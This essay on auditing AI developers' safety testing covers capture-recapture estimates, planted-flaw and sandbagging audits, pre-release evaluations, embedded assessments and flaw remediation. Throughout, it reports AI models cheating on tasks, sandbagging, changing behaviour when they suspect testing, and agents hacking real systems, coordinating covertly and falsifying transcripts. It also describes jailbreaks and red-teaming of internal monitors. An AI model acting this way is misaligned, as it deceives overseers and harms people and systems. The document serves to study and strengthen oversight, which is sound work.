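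Suppose the auditor's own team attacks the model without seeing the developer's list. It finds 25 flaws, of which 10 are among the developer's 40. The developer therefore found 40% of the auditor's flaws. If it also found 40% of all flaws, the total is 100:

**40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100**

This is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. The two teams found 55 different flaws between them, so about 45 remain that neither knows about.

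The formula can be biased when the numbers are small, and it fails if the teams have no flaws in common, because it then divides by zero. A correction by the statistician Chapman avoids both problems by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

**(41 × 26 ÷ 11) − 1 ≈ 96**

The estimate is still rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 60 to 130.

Both formulas assume that the teams work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. The second assumption is nearly always false. Suppose the model really has 200 flaws, 20 of them easy to find and 180 hard:

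| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present in the model | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Found by the developer | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Found by the auditor | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Found by both | 8 | 2 | 10 |

The auditor sees only the last column, except for its top figure, and estimates 100 flaws, half the true total. The estimate is too low because both teams found many of the same easy flaws. Their lists therefore overlapped more than they would have if all the flaws had been equally hard to find, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate.

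*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) measured this bias by simulating pairs of inspectors who looked for 30 defects in a document. The median Chapman estimate was only 3% too low when each inspector had a 45% chance of finding any given defect, but 57% too low when two-thirds of the defects were hard to find, with a 5% chance each.

El-Emam and Laitenberger still recommended Chapman's formula for deciding whether to inspect a document again, because an inaccurate total can lead to the right decision. However, *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections*, which used data from actual inspections, found that with fewer than four inspectors no model was accurate enough and the underestimates were substantial. An AI auditor would struggle to assemble four independent red teams, so it should treat the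 estimated total as a rough guide.

Easy flaws make the developer's testing look better than it is, so a bad score is more believable than a good one. If the comparison suggests that the developer found only 40% of flaws, the true share is probably lower. The bias reverses when the teams have different specialties. If the auditor mostly attacks in languages that the red team doesn't speak, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimated total will be too high.

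The estimate also depends heavily on what counts as the same flaw, since two jailbreaks may use the same trick in different words. If a strict judge accepts only five matches instead of ten, the Lincoln-Petersen estimate doubles to 200. If a lenient judge accepts 15, it falls to 67. The auditor should write down the matching rule before seeing either list.

A developer could also pad its list by logging every wording of a jailbreak as a separate flaw. If this raised its count from 40 to 80, the estimated total would rise to 200, but the developer would still have found 10 of the 25 flaws the auditor found. The auditor should therefore publish the share of its flaws that the developer also found more prominently than the estimated total. It should also break that share down by severity, since a red team could catch most of the trivial flaws and miss the worst ones.

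Common Criteria evaluators find more by reading the developer's tests first. But an auditor that has read the developer's list of known flaws will steer towards or away from them, which spoils the comparison between the two teams. The auditor can get both benefits by attacking the model without the list for the first few weeks and reading it afterwards. Before the auditor starts, the developer should give a dated copy of the list to a third party, so that the developer can't add the auditor's discoveries to it.

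### Why 70% and 40% can both be honest

The same red team found 70% of the planted flaws and 40% (10 out of 25) of the auditor's. Chance could explain the difference, because the 95% interval for the auditor's flaws is about 23% to 59%, which overlaps with the interval for the planted flaws. A team that finds 55% of all flaws could produce both results. But if the team were equally likely to find either kind of flaw, a gap this large would appear only about one time in 20.

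The two sets of flaws more likely differed in difficulty. In the table above, the red team finds 80% of easy flaws and about 13% of hard ones. If 17 of the 20 planted flaws were easy and three were hard, it would find 14 on average, or 70%. The auditor's 25 flaws included 15 hard ones, so the red team had found only 10 of the 25. It had found 20% of all 200 flaws.

A developer that truthfully says its red team finds 70% of flaws could therefore still mislead people unless it says which flaws. In the audit risk model, the auditor needs 179 clean attempts if the red team finds 70% of flaws and 248 if it finds 40%. The auditor should use 40%, though even this may be too high.

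### Counting what outsiders find after release

Users and researchers will also find flaws once the model is public. Suppose that within six months they report 20 that were present at release but missing from the developer's list. That means the model had at least 60 flaws at release, and internal testing found at most 40 of them, or 67%. This upper limit is already below the 70% of planted flaws that the red team found, and reports of more missed flaws would lower it further.

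This method gives only an upper limit. The comparison of two teams uses the share of one team's findings that the other also found, but calculating the share of outsiders' findings that were on the developer's list would be wrong here, because the developer has presumably fixed many of the listed flaws and outsiders can't rediscover them. Few reports may also mean that few people use the model, or that people who find a good jailbreak keep it to themselves. The count comes too late to affect the release, though it can be used to judge how far to trust the testing of the next model.

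Anthropic wants an internal red team that finds jailbreaks better than all its bug bounty participants combined, and it would need a count of this kind to know whether it has one. In the pilot sabotage report that METR reviewed, Anthropic (2025) used a similar check on its audit of Claude Opus 4. Its own later tests, which used new or better methods, generally agreed with the audit. The most worrying new finding was that the model readily encouraged simulated users who had serious delusions. Anthropic had tested for this briefly before release and was reassured because the model usually countered delusional claims early in a conversation. A larger study found that it did so less reliably as the conversation went on. The original test had stopped too soon, a mistake that is easy to make and hard to notice from the results.

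In March 2026 the outside evaluator METR found some minor misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR concluded that the assessment was not very sensitive and that similar behaviours might remain undetected. METR recorded 19 runs in which the model cheated on METR's tasks, compared with five for its predecessor, but it had not checked the two models in the same way.

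### Experiments with deliberately flawed models

AI researchers have already planted flaws in models. In March 2025, according to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company published a study of a model it had trained to have a hidden objective. It had challenged teams of human researchers to discover the objective. The exercise was hard to repeat because people can't take part again once they know the answer, and there are too few experts to keep recruiting new ones.

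Anthropic therefore built AI agents to play instead. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling many agents' findings raised this to 42%. Tools for looking inside the model and searching its training data were key to success. Outside auditors normally have neither unless the developer provides them, so this result supports giving auditors deep access.

Another agent, which held hundreds of test conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours. That is 70% again, but with only ten behaviours the 95% confidence interval is about 40% to 89%. The agent also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read.

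Anthropic cited these two exercises in its sabotage report as initial evidence that its audits can detect dangerous patterns of behaviour, but acknowledged that sabotage could take many other forms. The evidence is relevant but thin, because Anthropic designed both the flaws and the methods for finding them.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses. Using ordinary conversation, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The most helpful extra tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current agent would probably do better.

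The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained in one way, but the tool hardly helped on some of the models trained in other ways. An auditor that planted flaws only in the easier way would greatly overestimate how well the red team finds flaws.

Different methods also found different behaviours. In ordinary conversation, the agent identified a hidden behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. When it could also read the results of Petri, a program that runs many test conversations automatically, it identified the animal welfare behaviour in 37 runs and the deference in 41. The overall success rates were fairly close, at 35.5% and 30.9%, so an auditor that compared only the totals would not see that each method caught behaviours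 the other often missed.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) reports a much worse result. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding abilities during tests. The other three were harmless but had odd habits meant to cause false alarms. After 160 person-hours, the investigating team had classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

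The score comes from one team whose opponents were trying to fool it, so it doesn't show how often auditors miss sandbagging in general. Models trained directly to hide their abilities may be harder to catch than models that learn to do it by accident. The false accusations are still a warning, and they came to light only because the exercise included harmless models. Taylor and colleagues also found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full ability every time. The same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A developer may therefore be able to remove sandbagging that it can't reliably detect.

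### Has an outsider measured a developer's testing?

The closest match to the planted-flaw method is Anthropic's test of its own audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two benign ones. They then ran a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-release audit, in which an automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts. Bowman, who has a similar role in the real audits, had two hours to sort the models without knowing which was which, and he classified all five correctly.

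Catching three out of three is limited evidence, because an audit that catches only half of such saboteurs would still have a 1 in 8 chance of catching all three. The researchers also had not trained these models to hide what they were doing, and they say subtle sabotage that resembles honest mistakes would be much harder to detect.

The exercise did expose a weakness in the audit. The agent's own report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, so an auditor who read only that summary would have passed the other two. The agent had recorded clear evidence against both in individual transcripts, but lost it when summarising thousands of them. Bowman found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

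No outside auditor is known to have planted flaws for a frontier developer's testers to find, or matched its own findings against a developer's list, and then published the share that the developer missed. In its March 2026 review, METR recommended red-teaming Anthropic's review processes, including its monitoring of coding agents and its scan for training tasks that reward bad behaviour. METR did part of this red-teaming later that month, but did not measure how many flaws Anthropic's tests miss. Anthropic says that it and OpenAI also assessed each other's models in 2025. Two companies testing the same model could provide the two lists that capture-recapture needs, if both recorded each flaw separately.

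Anthropic already has a procedure for this exercise, so an outside measurement would require little new work from it. An outsider such as METR would have to choose the planted behaviours, keep them secret until the end, and have the right to publish the score.

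## Running the auditor's own tests

An auditor that knows what share of flaws a red team misses can judge how far to trust internal testing, but to find the missed flaws it has to test the model itself. Outside evaluators have mostly done this shortly before release, through a remote connection to a nearly finished model. In 2026 a few also began working inside the companies, where they could combine their own tests with the developer's records.

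### Setting up a test before release

The evaluator starts by choosing a claim to test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) distinguishes claims about what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, and how it compares with other models. A fair comparison gives every model the same tools and budget, whereas a test of one model's best performance should use whatever tools suit that model.

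The claim also determines which version the evaluator needs. To learn whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, the evaluator should test it with the safeguards off, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the model refused. To check the invented developer's claim that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts to get prohibited help succeed, the evaluator should attack the complete system that customers will use. Either way, it should record which snapshot it tested, because the developer may keep changing the model until release. METR (2026) dated its observations on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to 23 September but published them on 9 November.

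The evaluator should also ask for reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. A wrong answer alone can't show whether the model made a mistake or failed on purpose. METR and Apollo Research have had these traces for their tests of OpenAI's models since GPT-5.

Tests take longer when people have to do more of the work by hand. In its first years, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, described three tiers of testing in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality checks and a report. Tests with some expert red-teaming and elicitation by hand take one to two weeks. Full red-teaming, perhaps with a trial on human volunteers, can take several weeks. A worrying result in one tier leads to testing in the next.

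Computing power can affect a test's result as much as time can. When AISI raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as what the model achieved on that budget, because the model might do better with a larger one.

The evaluator also has to repeat each test. AISI ran one hacking exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond its task in nine runs, or 21%. With only five runs, AISI would have had about a 31% chance of missing this behavior.

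Finally, the evaluator reports the claim, the model version, the tools, the budget and any checks for distorted results. It should also disclose the terms it worked under. According to METR's summary for Mythos 5.2, METR took no payment, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. METR had a remote connection to the model, but it also relied on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It concluded that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than an earlier model, Fable 5.1, at tasks with checkable answers, but probably could not fully automate AI research.

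### What outsiders have found

AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack that got the model to give prohibited hacking help on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI would presumably have blocked the attack if its own red team had found it first. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested, but the time its red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

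Outside tests can also reveal behaviour nobody was looking for. AISI was measuring Mythos 5's hacking skill when the model took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately allowed it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off.

Sometimes a developer finds a problem while preparing for an outside review. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company found a fourth in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The first search had missed the set of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

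These cases don't show how often outside tests find something new, because neither the auditor nor the developer has much reason to publicise a test that only confirmed the developer's results.

### Short windows, slow access and accidents

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers say they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks. They often share one connection, which limits how fast they can use the model.

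Suppose an evaluator has 50 hacking tasks and wants to run each five times with a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. If the connection allows 2 million tokens a minute, the full 25 billion will take almost nine days. An evaluator with five days would have to drop tasks, repeat them less often or cut the budget. Cutting it to 10 million tokens would bring the time down to 21 hours, but AISI's results suggest that the model would then look less capable than it is.

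Harder tests also cost more to build. A client asked the evaluation company EquiStamp for a benchmark based on serious, unpublished software flaws. EquiStamp's chief executive told Axios that buying information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. At that price, information about 20 flaws would cost $1–2 million, as much as some AAL-2 audits.

Developers can also decide not to take part. Jones reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without tests by the UK AI Security Institute, the first time it had done so (*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026). The EU's code requires signatories to give external evaluators adequate time and access, with exceptions.

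Testing a dangerous ability can cause harm. All four break-ins that Anthropic found happened because a configuration error had connected the models to the internet in tests built by the same outside partner. After its own incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed how it designed them. It resumed most of its testing around 1 October, about two months after reporting the incident.

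### Models that cheat

A model can score well by exploiting a mistake in the test instead of doing the task. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. People reviewed the successful attempts and found that the model had cheated in some. Counting only successes without cheating lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

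An evaluator that published only the first figure would have overstated the model's time horizon by more than a factor of two. That error is cautious when deciding whether the model is too dangerous to release, but it would be harmful if the developer wanted to rely on the model for safety work, such as checking other models.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, AISI reported in December 2026 that in 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered whether it might be in an evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

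A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and it may behave the same way whatever it believes. But its good behaviour becomes much weaker evidence. Suppose an auditor runs the test 100 times, the model behaves well every time, and it considers that it might be in a test in all but four runs. If the model misbehaved in 10% of situations where that thought didn't come up, it would still have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of behaving well in all four.

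Evaluators can compare conditions to estimate how much a test's set-up makes a model suspect that it is being tested. Apollo told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, but it may have answered honestly because it suspected a test of its alignment. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs of that suspicion in 52% of the reasoning traces, compared with none when the questions came without the threat.

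This method depends on the model writing its suspicions down. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from at most about 6 minutes for earlier models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

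Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its grounds were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that real people would be harmed. Models from other developers gave similar results. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. A model that justifies misconduct this way in a test may also do so in real use.

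### Which problems a process audit avoids

A process auditor doesn't need much time with the model, but it relies on results that have some of the same faults.

| Problem | In a process audit |
|---|---|
| Short time before release | Partly avoided, since the auditor can read records of earlier tests, though new ones arrive just as late |
| Slow, shared access to the model | Avoided, unless the auditor needs the model to help read the records |
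| Cost of building tests | Avoided, but reading the records of large tests can be expensive |
| Accidents during tests | The auditor causes none, but the developer's tests still can |
| Dependence on the developer's permission | Inherited, unless the law requires the audit |
| Models that cheat | Inherited, but the auditor can check how the developer looked for cheating |
| Models that suspect a test | Inherited, but the auditor can compare tests with records of real use |

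Evaluation awareness also affected Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with AISI's 96%, which counts runs in which the model only considered that it might be in a test. The 43% is arguably more worrying because it includes an effect on behaviour. Cheema points out that Anthropic did little to estimate how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous.

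A process auditor should ask for that estimate. It could also examine transcripts of the model's everyday work inside the company, where the model has less reason to expect a test. An outsider with only a remote connection can't examine those transcripts.

### Combining tests with company records

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, used both approaches to study "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents that run inside a company without anyone's knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal model and read its raw reasoning. They also gave METR confidential information about how they used and monitored AI.

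METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Tests of the models helped to show what the agents could do and whether they might try to cause harm. METR needed the companies' records to judge whether an attempt would succeed, since that depends on monitoring and security. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very hard to stop. METR needed both kinds of evidence to reach this conclusion, because the risk depends on how capable the agents are relative to the security they face.

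The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR would not disclose the withdrawal. The public therefore knows that four companies stayed, but cannot tell whether any others withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymise their confidential information, and METR noted a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

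### Three weeks inside Anthropic

The *Frontier Risk Report* also drew on an exercise that a member of Anthropic's staff had proposed separately. In this exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. The employee found weaknesses in the monitoring's coverage and reliability, including one that would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls the exercise the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

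Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but METR examined only some of the monitoring. METR's public account does not mention testing what happened after a monitor raised an alarm, such as whether a person reviewed it in time. It also describes no formal process for escalating a problem if Anthropic had refused to fix it.

### The investigation at OpenAI

The second embedded assessment followed the breach of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI had been running a hacking benchmark on tens of thousands of AI agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 had set up a way to communicate and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and tried to learn how the scoring worked so that they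 could cheat. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI took at least a week to realise its own models were responsible, and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, went to OpenAI's offices in late July. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. They could investigate only seven agreed questions, such as which models took part, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)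 says that OpenAI limited the work to events from 7 to 13 July. METR gives 26 June as the formal start of the period, but almost all the transcripts it reviewed were from 7 July or later. A later incident, in which agents broke into some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, was also out of scope.

The investigators could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had shut its own researchers out too. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to ask for data. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected for signs of intrusion. After they objected that this was incomplete, OpenAI supplied an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen with a broader search. To check the new set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. They concluded that the set included the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant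 messages. Any process auditor could use this method to check whether a developer has handed over complete records.

The investigators had AI agents read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts because people would have taken too long. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 50 hours to read a transcript of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, and 65,000 hours to read 1,300 of that length. Many of the transcripts were several times longer. The agents used about $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. They overlooked data, invented differences between datasets and played down at least one plainly deceptive act. METR saw no sign that they had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. A model from another company would have been a safer choice, if OpenAI had been willing to let it read the transcripts.

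The records were not fully reliable either, because the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. AI auditors have to consider whether the model altered the evidence, in addition to the usual concern that staff might.

OpenAI could redact any confidential information except the broad scope and terms of the work. It let METR quote at most 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, so METR paraphrased others. METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where the report noted an omission.

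### Seven questions for an embedded assessment

Dario Amodei promised to host embedded evaluators at Anthropic, who would have ongoing access, including desks and company laptops. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea. Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and its evaluators need to settle before such an assessment starts.

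| Question | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what agents can do; the models' alignment | At least these three |
| How should they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as comparable employees |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed time, a flexible time, or permanently | Permanently |
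| When should they come? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | If they can't stay permanently, on a schedule and after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
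| Who should hear about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, or the government | A senior employee, then the board; eventually the government if they fail to act |

The case for keeping auditors permanently at AI companies is strong because the companies constantly change their models and monitoring. In other industries, the US nuclear regulator already stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and American bank examiners work continuously at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. Compared with these arrangements, Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months at OpenAI are only a start.

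A permanent team of evaluators can also test a model during training. Charnock and colleagues cite research on OpenAI's o3 in which signs that the model suspected it was being tested rose from 2% to more than 20% during one stage of training. Tests of an earlier version may therefore reveal behaviour that the finished model would hide. Such a team could also test models that the developer never intends to release.

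### Objections about secrecy, cost and closeness

Developers worry that embedded evaluators will learn trade secrets, including some they overhear. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators use company laptops, work away from unrelated projects and leave their notes for inspection. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a competitor, and argue that evaluators might then pose less risk than employees, who can sometimes move to a rival immediately. That argument is fair for people who change jobs, but METR assesses several competing companies at once, so a developer may also want a promise that different people will work on each.

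An AI developer that invites evaluators in also takes a legal risk, because their work may create evidence that someone can use against the developer. An American court, for example, once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A competitor that refuses evaluators avoids this risk. Charnock and colleagues recommend guarantees that developers cannot block publication. They also mention the option of giving developers that right, which might persuade more of them to take part, but a developer would be most tempted to use it when the findings were worst.

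The cost is manageable. Placing two permanent evaluators at each of the six companies in the White House accord would require a team of 12, and a single large investigation could add several hundred thousand dollars in computing costs. Finding 12 qualified people is harder, and organisations such as METR might have to take them off tests of new models. Charnock and colleagues expect demand to increase the number of evaluators over time.

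The most serious objection is the auditor's closeness to the company. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships affected the *Frontier Risk Report*. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. At OpenAI, it knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and this influenced its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions in both reports.

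Besides rotating the evaluators, Charnock et al. suggest having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings. Either measure would help if evaluators became too friendly with the developer's staff. But the organisation that employs the evaluators would still need the developer's permission to return. As Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios, evaluators "have to stay on their good side". A legal right of access would remove much of that pressure.

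## Checking how the developer fixes flaws after release

However thoroughly a developer and its auditors test a model, other people will find flaws they missed. Sven Cattell, who organised public red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON, argues that no test before release can be complete, so a developer should be judged by how it receives and repairs flaws. If Cattell is right, an auditor should worry less about whether the invented developer's list of 40 flaws is complete and more about how the developer responds when somebody reports a flaw that isn't on it.

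### What Common Criteria asks for

Common Criteria has a family of requirements for how developers fix flaws after release, labelled ALC_FLR. It has three components, each including everything in the one before. The table follows the wording in the *Assurance Package for Flaw Remediation* (2024) from NIAP, the US body in charge of the scheme.

| Component | What the developer must have |
|---|---|
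| ALC_FLR.1 | Written procedures for tracking every reported flaw in every release, describing its effect, recording progress on a correction, and getting information and fixes to users |
| ALC_FLR.2 | Also a way for users to report flaws, a procedure for acting on every report, and safeguards against fixes that introduce new flaws |
| ALC_FLR.3 | Also a timely response, named points of contact, and a register of users who automatically receive reports and fixes for flaws that might affect them |

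For all three components, the evaluator must confirm that the developer's information meets the requirements for content and presentation. In practice, the evaluator reads the procedures but does not have to follow a real flaw from report to repair. The text also sets no time limit for a "timely" response. A developer could therefore pass with excellent procedures but too few staff to carry them out.

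No EAL includes ALC_FLR, probably because an EAL grades what a laboratory has established by the end of an evaluation. Common Criteria (2022) treats maintaining that assurance while the product is in use as a separate matter. An early supplement, Common Criteria (2002), applies flaw remediation only to flaws discovered after the evaluation. ALC_FLR doesn't depend on any other requirement, so a maker can add it to any level. According to ICCC's *The Rise of Flaw Remediation* (2026), a conference talk summary, nearly half of all security targets claim it, and claims rose by about 80% between 2021 and 2025.

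### Damage that a fix can't undo

Cattell's argument works best for flaws that do little harm before somebody reports them. If a chatbot starts giving bad advice about tax returns, the developer can correct it within days and most users will lose little. But if a jailbreak produces working instructions for a biological weapon, whoever received the instructions will still have them after the developer blocks the jailbreak. Somebody who wants such instructions also has no reason to report the flaw.

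A developer also can't repair downloaded copies of an open-weight model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. A similar case in Common Criteria is a product whose software nobody can change. NIAP does not expect the maker of such a product to have a remediation process "beyond a full replacement of the product". Even replacement wouldn't work for an open-weight model, because the developer can't make people delete their old copies.

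For open-weight models, fixing flaws well after release cannot make up for weak testing beforehand. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, a good repair record could justify reducing direct testing of claims where an error would be a nuisance, but it should not reduce testing of claims where an error could kill many people.

### What counts as a flaw

Because a language model's answers vary, a developer can dismiss a single bad one as bad luck.

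In 2024 Cattell's group, AI Village, tried a stricter kind of report at DEF CON. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes the trial as a large-scale attempt to put earlier recommendations on flaw disclosure into practice. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* says that the organisers defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document in which a developer describes what its model is for and how well it works. Participants had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. Under the rules in AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, the model's developer accepted or rejected each report, and independent experts could mediate disputes. Nearly 500 people took part, and even newcomers found vulnerabilities, according to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*.

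Suppose a user finds that the invented developer's model gives prohibited help when the request is written as a scene from a play. If the trick works in 3 of 20 attempts, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a trick with a 1% success rate would work at least 3 times in only about 1 of every 1,000 sets of 20 attempts.

The developer might still reject the report. The developer claimed that fewer than 1 in 100 attempts succeed, and that average can hold across all the tricks people try even if one trick works 15% of the time. But an attacker who knows that trick will use it every time, so the average understates the risk from that attacker. The developer should state a maximum success rate for any single method, and the auditor should ask for one.

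Another weakness of defining flaws by the model card is that a developer can have few flaws by promising little, just as a maker can earn a high EAL with a modest security target. Slashdot quotes Cattell, who seems aware of the problem, complaining that documentation of what models "are supposed to even do is fragmented". An auditor can reduce the problem by agreeing with the developer on a list of outcomes that count as flaws whatever the card says. For the most dangerous outcomes, such as a complete set of weapon instructions, a single occurrence should be enough to count as a flaw.

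### Why a fix may not hold

The developer could respond to the play-script report by updating its misuse filter to catch the trick. The filter might then catch scripts in English but miss them in Portuguese, or miss a short story that uses the same trick. Retraining the model may work more broadly, but it can also change unrelated behaviour. The model might start refusing to help a novelist with a murder scene, or become easier to fool in some other way.

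Replaying the reported prompts would reveal none of this, so the auditor needs four sets of prompts to re-test a fix:

- the original prompts, to confirm that the developer fixed what the user reported
- new variants that the developer has not seen, in other languages and formats or split across several conversations
- harmless requests that resemble the attack, to see whether refusals have increased
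- prompts for flaws that the developer fixed earlier, to see whether any have come back

The auditor also needs to run each attack many times. If the fix has only reduced an attack's success rate from 15% to 5%, there is still a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten attempts will all fail. The auditor would need 59 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%.

ALC_FLR.1 requires the developer to track flaws in each release. An AI developer should track flaws in every version that customers can still reach, including older ones that businesses have built into their own products. The auditor should also repeat the tests on the next model, because the fix may not carry over.

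### Reporting channels and legal protection

A developer can fix only the flaws it knows about. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre, Klyman and colleagues proposed three changes to how outsiders report flaws in AI systems. Researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and use a standard report form, so that developers could reproduce and rank the flaws more easily. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who look for them in good faith. A shared system would pass each report to everyone it might concern, because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on another's.

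The legal promise matters because finding a jailbreak usually means breaking the developer's terms of use. A researcher who fears being sued or losing an account may stay silent or post the jailbreak anonymously. An auditor can read the developer's policy and then check whether the developer has suspended the accounts of people who reported flaws to it.

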